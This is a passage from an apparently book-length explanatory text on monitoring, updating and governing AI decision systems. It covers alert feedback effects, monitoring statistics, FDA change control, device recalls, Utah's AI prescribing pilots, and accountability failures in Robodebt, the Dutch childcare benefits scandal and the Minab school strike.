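If staff prevent a share e of the emergencies the alert warns of, the apparent predictive value is (1 − e) times the true one, and a true sensitivity of s appears as (1 − e)s / (1 − es). The model therefore looks worse as staff prevent more emergencies. A manager who saw a predictive value of 7% and switched off the alert would cause 50 more emergencies per 1,000 patients.

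Retraining on these records can do the same harm without anyone deciding to, as in the child-welfare example. If staff prevent half of the emergencies, flagged patients appear in the records to have a 20% risk, when it would be 40% without help. Suppose the model gives all the flagged patients the same risk estimate and the alert threshold is 30%. After retraining, it would stop flagging them, and emergencies among them would rise from 30 to 60.

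To avoid this, the hospital can ask the clinician who examines a flagged patient to record whether the patient needed treatment at that moment. That would give a predictive value near 40% however well the treatment worked, although the alert may influence the clinician's judgment. The hospital can also compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as the Stanford researchers did. Withholding a random share of alerts would give the clearest answer, but it is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alert helps.

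### A monitoring plan

The team should write its monitoring plan before launch, while it can still record the approved version's normal figures for later comparison.

Monitoring starts with a log of every case, flagged or not. The log should include the inputs as the model received them, the score, the threshold, the model version, any message the system sent, what staff did and the eventual outcome. Reviewers need the unflagged cases to look for ones the system missed. Because the log contains sensitive records, the monitoring plan should also limit who can read it and say when the organisation will delete it.

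The next choice is which measures to track. Some are available almost at once and others take months.

| Measure | Available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs | Same day | A data feed has broken |
| Share of cases flagged | Same day | Patients, equipment or software have changed |
| Time from alert to examination | Same week | Staff are overloaded or have stopped trusting the alert |
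| Share of alerts that clinicians confirm | Same week | The model predicts less well |
| Missed cases, partly from a random sample of unflagged patients | Weeks or months | The model overlooks a new kind of case |
| Error counts by group | Months | One group bears more of the errors |

Each measure needs an alarm limit. Suppose a hospital has 150 alerts a month and clinicians normally confirm 40% of them, an average of 60. The standard deviation of that count is √(150 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 6. If the limit is two standard deviations below the average, the hospital investigates any month with fewer than 48 confirmed alerts. Chance alone would cause that about once every four or five years. If the true confirmation rate fell to 30%, the alarm would go off in about two-thirds of months.

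A limit of three standard deviations (fewer than 42) would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would detect the same fall in only about a quarter of months. Detection is harder with fewer alerts. A ward with 15 a month, using a two-deviation limit, would detect the fall in only 13% of months, so it should combine several months or share data with similar wards. Tracking many measures makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given month, a third of months would have at least one. Sensitive limits therefore belong on the measures linked to the worst hazards.

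Lenders have to wait longer to find out whether a model's predictions were right. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans in January and expects 60 defaults within a year, half of them in the first six months. By July it should have seen 30, and chance would normally keep the number between about 19 and 41. If there are 45, the lender has a warning six months before the full year's results are in. It has to compare January's loans with earlier loans of the same age, because last month's borrowers have had little time to default and including them would make the overall default rate look too low.

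The plan also has to name the person who responds to an alarm and set a deadline for the response. It makes sense for that person to check the data feed first, then any changes in equipment or record-keeping, then how staff are using the output, and the model last. Retraining a model to fit a broken sensor's readings would make things worse.

Finally, the plan should list the events that suspend the system without a meeting. A hospital might choose a death or serious injury that the alert may have contributed to, an alarm nobody has explained within two weeks, or a month in which nobody checked the outcomes. The last is easy to leave out, but a hospital that has stopped checking no longer has evidence that the alert is safe.

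### Planned changes

Developers also change their systems to fix faults or respond to drift. In the US, a significant change to an authorised medical device can require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the developer get certain future changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI.

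The plan is optional and has three parts. The developer describes each planned change, sets out how it will make and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The second part covers the data, the retraining, the results that the new version must achieve, and how the developer will release it, tell users and monitor it. In a January 2025 webinar on the previous version of the guidance, the FDA advised developers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. A plan might cover retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, or accepting images from another make of scanner. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

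The webinar's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows the developer to make detection faster if sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. When retraining makes the model 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, the developer can release it without a new submission. The plan does not mention changing the dose of the drug, so the developer must go back to the FDA to use the system with a different dose.

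A finding that two versions are "statistically equivalent" is weak evidence if the test was small. If the old version found 90 of 100 cancers and the new one finds 86, the difference could easily be due to chance, but chance could also hide a real decline. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 cancers. Small losses can also accumulate. If each version only had to come within 2 points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points. The FDA asks developers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device and to consider the combined effect of all changes, which guards against this.

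### When the supplier changes the model

A change control plan works when the developer decides what changes. But many newer tools send their text to a language model run by another company, which may update or retire the model on its own schedule. A tool that summarises disability claims could therefore behave differently from one day to the next, even if the department using it has changed nothing.

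The department can ask in its contract for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and a period in which both versions are available. It should keep a set of files with known answers and run them through any new version before switching. Suppose the old and new versions each leave out an important fact in 20 of 400 files. Their error rates are equal, but if they both fail on only 8 of those files, the new version fails on 12 that the old one handled correctly. Caseworkers who have learned where the old version makes mistakes will look in the wrong places. The department should run each file several times, since a model can give different summaries of the same file.

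Some suppliers will not promise a fixed version. The department can then run a small set of test files every day, which will catch large changes quickly but probably miss subtle ones. For a decision that could cut off someone's income, the lack of a fixed version is a good reason to choose another supplier.

### What happens to approved medical AI

Software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of healthcare AI safety, cites an analysis that found updates for 44.9% of radiology AI devices authorised by the FDA. Public evidence on how well these devices are monitored comes mostly from recalls. A recall can be a correction that leaves the product on the market, as with Waymo's software recalls.

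In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to FDA recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. When the study ended in November 2024, 59% of the recalls were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so the recalls are not independent, and a few products could account for much of the pattern. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

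*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Both studies found that recalls are uncommon and often come early. Their evidence that better testing before approval prevents recalls is less consistent. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies, but their interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Their conclusion that missing information was associated with more recalls is stronger than that interval supports.

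A low recall rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that about 95% of the devices work well, or that nobody is checking them closely enough to find the faults. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a problem. Recall records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include how often each device is used or how many hospitals check its results.

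### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults pay the company Nolla Health $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, and must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a clinician. The company says in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) that physicians check less as the pilot goes on.

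| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None given |

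Accounts of the schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser says the second stage alone covers about 500 patients, so sampling would start after about the 600th. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches the table on the type and frequency of review.

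To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A severe adverse event must be reported within 24 hours and returns every prescription to physician review. This design is sensible because reducing oversight requires evidence and a decision, while increasing it is automatic.

These samples are small, though. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% on 100 cases. By the rule used earlier for trials without failures, finding no serious events in 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of 0.6%.

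In the third stage, the chance of finding a problem depends on how many cases physicians review. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one wrong prescription.

| Cases reviewed | 5% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 99% | 39% |

If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would give 100 reviews. Those reviews would quickly reveal an error rate of 5%, but would find an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 only about once in ten months. It would take about 3,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing such an error. Sampling weekly could reveal a problem sooner but would not change these chances for the same number of reviews.

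The table assumes the reviewer recognises every wrong prescription. If reviewers caught only 30% of them, 100 reviews would have a 26% chance of revealing a 1% error rate, not 63%. The results also apply only to patients like those in the sample. If five of the first 100 patients had dark skin and the AI made no mistakes with those five, its error rate for patients with dark skin could still be as high as 45%. The state could reduce this uncertainty by having physicians review extra cases from small groups and from patients who only just qualified.

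Utah has already learned a similar lesson from an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic could originally seek the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs, so that good results with a common drug aren't taken as evidence about a rare one.

That pilot also shows that agreement is an imperfect measure of correctness. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had approved 97% of the renewals. If physicians disagree this often, whether the AI meets a 95% target depends partly on which physicians the company chooses. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and the state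 has since started an independent one.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had learned about the pilot only after launch and wanted the state to suspend it. The pilot continued, but the state set up a working group with the board, whose members helped plan the acne pilot.

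Acne treatment is a reasonable place to test this kind of oversight because a poor choice of cream is usually easy to correct. The same sampling would be far too weak for a drug that could kill 1 patient in 1,000.

### Reporting incidents

An organisation that monitors only its own systems cannot tell whether others have had the same failure. Article 73 of the EU AI Act addresses this by requiring developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread breaches or disruption of infrastructure. Deployers must tell the developer and the authorities about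 serious incidents they find. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, these duties depend on the postponed rules for classifying systems, so they probably have little effect on listed systems yet.

Someone first has to connect the harm to the system. When a model misses a cancer, the result looks like any other late diagnosis. A hiring model that wrongly rejects slightly more women than men may produce no event that anyone would call an incident, and only error counts would reveal the difference. The Act's definition also leaves out near misses, such as a wrong dose that a nurse notices in time, even though they reveal the same faults that injuries do.

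Public databases have different gaps. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports, so they contain more dramatic failures of famous products than wrong decisions in benefits offices. The FDA's database of device problems takes reports from manufacturers and others. *From model failure to system harm* found that 16% of 266 reports about devices with machine learning described harm and 4% described near misses, but it warns that such reports can't give a reliable rate of harm.

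The database doesn't show how often people use each device. If one product has ten reports from a million uses and another has two from 10,000, the second product's report rate is 20 times higher, though it looks safer in the database. Incident reports are still valuable for hazard analysis, where a team needs to know what can go wrong more than how often it does.

### Taking a system out of use

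Suspension is meant to be temporary. Deployers should withdraw a system permanently if they can't find or fix the fault, if the old method or a newer one now gives better results, or if the supplier ends support. Utah can end its agreements at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules on prescribing apply again.

Few organisations can easily return to making decisions without a model. After several years of using one, the staff who knew the old procedure may have left, and managers may have cut the posts it needed. A deployer can preserve the ability to switch back by having staff decide some cases each month without the model, which also shows how well they would do if it became unavailable.

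Withdrawal also leaves people partway through a decision. Acne patients would need a clinician to take over their treatment, and welfare applicants would need someone to decide their claims. If the fault may have affected earlier decisions, the deployer should use its log to find those cases, tell the people involved and reconsider the decisions, starting with people who are still losing money or treatment. The deployer could not do this if it had deleted the log along with the model.

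## How accountability failed in three government programmes

Tests, audits and monitoring protect people only if someone acts on the results. In Australia, officials ignored legal warnings and claimed false debts from welfare recipients for years. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The US military may also have failed to act on warnings before a missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, so the cause is not yet established.

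### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Robodebt, as it is popularly known, was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. It used simple automation without machine learning. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved, explains the method. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the department worked from a yearly total held by the tax office. The department's software divided that total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their earnings.

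Let b(y) be the benefit due to someone who earns y in a fortnight, r the income they reported for that fortnight, and Y their yearly income. Then

alleged debt = Σ [b(r) − b(Y/26)],

where the sum covers the fortnights on benefits in which the average exceeded the reported income.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Two people claim it for the last 13 fortnights of the year and report no income. One lost her job halfway through the year, so her reports are true, but the other worked all year and reported falsely.

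| | Lost her job | Hid his earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | A$1,000 for 26 fortnights |
| Yearly total | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Real debt | Nothing | A$5,850 |

The yearly total doesn't show the difference between these two people. Averaging is reliable for someone with steady earnings, but the Royal Commission into the scheme found that many recipients' pay varied a lot from fortnight to fortnight. The department could have discovered the problem before launch by comparing averages with payslips in a few hundred old cases.

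The department left it to recipients to disprove the inference and demanded repayment if they couldn't. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone contacted in late 2016 might have needed payslips more than six years old, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. A person who had moved and never saw the letter could also end up with a debt.

### The legal advice and the Ombudsman

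Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the plan, and in November 2014 they advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Yet the proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

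By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation. According to the Royal Commission, officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice, falsely explained that the scheme had changed since then, and withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. The anti-corruption investigators concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law, and the department restarted the scheme, which it had paused in January.

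That report probably did more harm than no report, because it gave the government an answer to its critics. The Ombudsman was independent and had legal powers, but still relied on the officials under investigation to explain the most important document. If the Ombudsman had asked for the original instructions to the lawyers, that might have revealed the deception.

Some recipients appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal, so it avoided a higher-level ruling that would have been harder to ignore.

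In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. That was almost five years after the first advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes how little interest officials took in whether the scheme was legal, and how far some went to please ministers who wanted savings.

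### Refunds without prosecutions

Most victims learned about the scheme when a letter or a debt collector told them they owed money. The government eventually cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to refund what people had paid. It also settled a class action in 2020, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June, according to an overview of the inquiry by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

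Money could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Holding individuals responsible took longer and achieved less. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023, but the investigation did not start until April 2025. The resulting report, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson. It found none by the other four, who included Morrison, the minister for social services when officials developed the proposal. The investigators did not refer anyone to prosecutors because key admissions made during their inquiry are inadmissible in a criminal trial, so a prosecutor would have needed other evidence.

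### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff were not told why a file had received a high score, so they had little basis for questioning the score.

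A separate fraud team investigated childcare agencies it thought were helping parents to cheat, and the authority stopped benefits for families who used those agencies. The authority found many victims this way, not through the model, so removing nationality from the model would not have helped them.

The recovery rule ruined people. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove payment of only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, the parent had not paid the full cost and so had no right to any benefit. A proportionate rule would recalculate the benefit on the €11,500 that the parent could account for.

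| | Strict rule | Proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit the parent may keep | €0 | €9,583 |
| Amount to repay | €10,000 | €417 |

Under the strict rule, the parent repays 24 times as much for a €500 gap in the paperwork. Even if a model had identified incomplete paperwork perfectly for every nationality, the rule would still have driven families into debt.

Parents who went to court usually got no help. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate approach.

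Managers had heard objections well before that. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, concluded in a memo that it had treated parents wrongly in one investigation of a childcare agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament learned about the memo only in 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion and also recommended compensation in *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, an August 2017 report about 232 parents in the same investigation.

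The parents knew their benefits had stopped, but often didn't know what they had supposedly done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A lawyer, two newsrooms and several members of parliament took years to work out what had happened. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary report from December 2020, found fault with officials, ministers, judges and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned the next month.

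The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. Those whose losses exceeded the standard payment can ask for more, but they generally have to reconstruct how a debt from ten years ago affected their work, home and health. Many were still waiting in 2025. By then, Palmen had joined the government as the state secretary in charge of compensation.

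### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of their war on Iran, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. They had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and supports military commanders, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other published counts differ.

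Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. According to Air Force Times, satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website. Investigators' preliminary finding, reported in March, was that US Central Command, which ran the US campaign, had used coordinates from a database that still listed the school as part of the compound.

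A US analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. The note never reached commanders, and staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

Commanders reportedly had a second chance to catch the mistake. Sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* said databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against newer imagery or data, as the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains. A further check, called target vetting,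 is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

The role of AI is the least certain part. Officials familiar with the unpublished Pentagon report say it attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

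Both accounts could be true, because software can work as designed on a false record and people can trust the result too readily. But a company's statement that its software worked does not show that the design was safe. A good design might have prevented anyone from approving a target with an old record.

Reports conflict on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Oman Observer says it does not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the school strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

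Each possible cause would make different people responsible, and different records would be needed to check it.

| Possible cause | Who would have to answer for it | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the database | Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it | History of the entry and of each review |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Central Command | Log of each warning and who dismissed it |
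| The software hid the age of the data or gave the site too high a priority | Palantir, and the officials who accepted the software | Software version, inputs and what users saw |
| Staff had too little time or help to check | Leaders who set the pace and cut the staff | Number of reviewers and time spent on each target |

Several of these may have contributed, and the pace alone is not enough to tell which. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but planners may have prepared and checked many of them weeks earlier.

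Within a week, two initial reviews indicated that the US was responsible. Cohen's sources say nobody then ordered the deeper intelligence review that would normally follow such a strike. Another official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace that review. The investigating officer came from outside Central Command but submitted the findings to it in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor says the report was still unpublished on 26 November.

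Others have reached conclusions without it. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed a war crime, and concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. Legal scholar Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon, not AI, is responsible. This is a strong argument about who should answer for the strike, and it does not depend on knowing exactly what the software did, but preventing another such strike requires knowing which safeguard failed.

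The families knew immediately that a missile had hit the school. According to the Associated Press (2026), the US military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit, but more than 120 days later the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings. The families therefore still have no official explanation they could use to seek compensation or contest the government's account.

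### Where the warnings stopped

The three programmes had little technology in common, but in each case someone inside government reportedly recorded the problem either before the worst harm occurred or long before anyone corrected it.

| | Early warning | Where it stopped | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, November 2014 | Officials left it out of the cabinet proposal | Public criticism, appeals and court cases |
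| Childcare benefits | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | Managers did not act on it | Work by a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |
| Minab, as reported | Analyst's note, 2019 | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database | The strike itself |

A better computer system might have carried the analyst's note to the people choosing targets, but it would not have helped with Robodebt, where officials understood the legal advice and concealed it. Both welfare programmes were supposed to recover money, so stopping them would have meant giving up savings that managers had promised. An organisation can guard against concealment by sending any negative legal opinion to the person who signs the approval without passing it through the project team.

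It also matters whether the recipient of a warning has to respond. Commanders could reportedly bypass the alerts about old data. Requiring a named officer to confirm the target from recent imagery would have slowed the campaign, a real disadvantage in a war, but it would also have recorded who made the decision.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. Robodebt shows that checking isn't enough by itself. Tribunal members repeatedly found that the department's answers were wrong, but they could not make the department stop.

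### Why redress is hard

To get redress, a person has to know that a decision was made about them, show that it was wrong and find a body that can put it right. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and that opaque systems make it difficult to establish why a result occurred. It also found that many regulators each deal with some of the harms but none coordinates the work, so some people are not covered by any of them.

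Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several organisations contribute to a decision. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Its records may show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, threshold or later processing that determined the result.

Suppose a lender uses a scoring service run by another company. An applicant refused in March complains in September, after the supplier has updated the model twice. The lender must answer the complaint but cannot reproduce the score. The supplier may be able to, but it has no duty to the applicant. A contract that requires the supplier to keep each version of the model, and to release the records when someone challenges a decision, would solve most of this problem.

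One department designed and ran Robodebt. The government already had the legal advice that showed what was wrong with the scheme, but the recipients couldn't see it, so better records would not have solved the problem. The committee wants liability to fall on those best placed to prevent harm. This would help when a powerful developer sells a faulty system to a small deployer, but it offers less protection when the same public body builds the system, uses it and controls the evidence.

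Placing the burden of proof on the organisation would help in both situations, because the organisation usually has better records than the person affected. But if the Australian department had to prove both debts in the earlier example, and had only the yearly totals, it could recover nothing from the worker who hid his earnings. The government accepted such losses when it cancelled all the debts based on averaging, including any that were correct.

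The Netherlands combined a standard payment with individual assessments for people who had lost more. Individual assessment can match compensation to the harm more closely, but it delays payment, and victims must again provide documents from years ago. A standard payment is faster, though it gives some people too much and others too little. For people already in debt because of an official mistake, a quick payment is the better starting point, provided that they can still claim more later.

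## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

Robodebt officials kept crucial legal advice from the ministers who approved the scheme. A committee that does receive every result still has to combine error counts, a list of hazards and patients' objections into one decision. It can add up scores, set a minimum for each dimension, or write an argument that connects the results.

### Adding up scores

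A weighted total is w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, where each q is a score between 0 and 1 and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a hospital compares two alerts this way, with a pass mark of 0.70.

| Dimension | Weight | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Share of alerts that reach a clinician | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Similar errors across groups | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Monitoring | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
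| Weighted total | | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Alert A wins, although nine out of ten of its warnings reach nobody.

*Right-to-Act* (2026) proves that, whatever the weights, a case can fail a required condition and still pass on a weighted score if its other scores are high enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) identifies the exception for yes-or-no checks. A rule that adds up the weights of the failed checks and refuses when the sum reaches a limit is equivalent to requiring every check to pass only when the limit is no higher than the smallest weight. Only 30 of the 114 settings tested met that condition, and in those 30 any single failure led to a refusal, so the weights made no difference.

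A geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so it penalises low scores more than a weighted total does. It gives alert A 0.59 and alert B 0.73. But alert A would pass again, at 0.71, if a quarter of its warnings reached a clinician, and no ward should accept that rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends using both kinds of total only as secondary summaries, publishing the weights before testing, and checking whether other plausible weights change the result. For example, moving 0.1 of the weight from accuracy to delivery lowers alert A's weighted total to 0.675, and it fails.

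### Setting minimums

If each dimension has a minimum, alert A fails no matter how accurate it is. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) adds the sensible rule that a system with too little evidence on a required dimension is incomplete, and nobody may release it until there is enough.

Strict minimums can also block a system that would save lives. Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients with sepsis a year, and staff recognise half of them early. A new alert would raise that to 78%, so staff would recognise 140 more patients early. If early treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15%, the alert would save about seven lives a year. A hospital that requires 80% early recognition would reject the alert and keep a method that achieves 50%. Requiring a stated improvement on the present method would avoid this mistake. A few minimums should still be absolute, such as obeying the law and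 having someone who can switch the system off.

Chance makes minimum standards unreliable for small groups. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of blameless people in each of ten groups, and the hospital's limit is 15%. If the hospital tests the system on 40 blameless people per group, there is a 65% chance that at least one group's measured rate will exceed the limit. A group with a true rate of 20% would still pass 29% of the time.

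*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) compares rules for deciding when to correct a gap between groups. Acting on the observed gap alone caused false alarms in 37% of the cases that needed no action. Weighing the statistical evidence reduced this to 4% but missed 5% of real bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adapt to a group's size and identify groups too small to show whether a gap exists. A minimum requirement therefore needs three possible results: met, not met, and can't tell.

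Some schemes set a minimum for each individual score as well as for the overall score. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) rates language models in finance from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. For high-stakes work, it recommends an average of at least 4 with no score below 3. Its default weights come from practitioners' judgement. As one alternative, it suggests calculating weights from records of which outputs reviewers accepted, but those weights would also reflect any tendency among reviewers to accept too much.

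### Writing an argument

A structured argument can show how the results depend on one another. For example, an alert helps a patient only if the model flags the patient, the message reaches a clinician and the clinician acts. If the model flags 80% of deteriorating patients, 10% of messages arrive and staff act on 90% of those, only about 7% of the patients can benefit (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9). The average of the three figures is 60%, but it does not measure how many patients can benefit.

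It is hard to decide when an argument is strong enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one measure, the share of raised doubts that have been resolved. But a team that has resolved nine doubts out of ten may have left open the one that matters, and it can raise its score by listing trivial doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says confidence should also depend on how severe the doubts are. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic".

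*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) usefully sorts the remaining doubts by type. The logic may be faulty, the evidence may be weak, a valid step in the argument may not suit the setting, or outside conditions may change. More testing can strengthen weak evidence but can't fix faulty logic, and only monitoring can deal with later changes.

The best way to decide whether to deploy a high-stakes system is to combine an argument for the decision as a whole with minimum requirements that guard against the few failures no benefit could excuse. A total score can help narrow a list of products but shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether to use one.

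### Two hospitals at 94%

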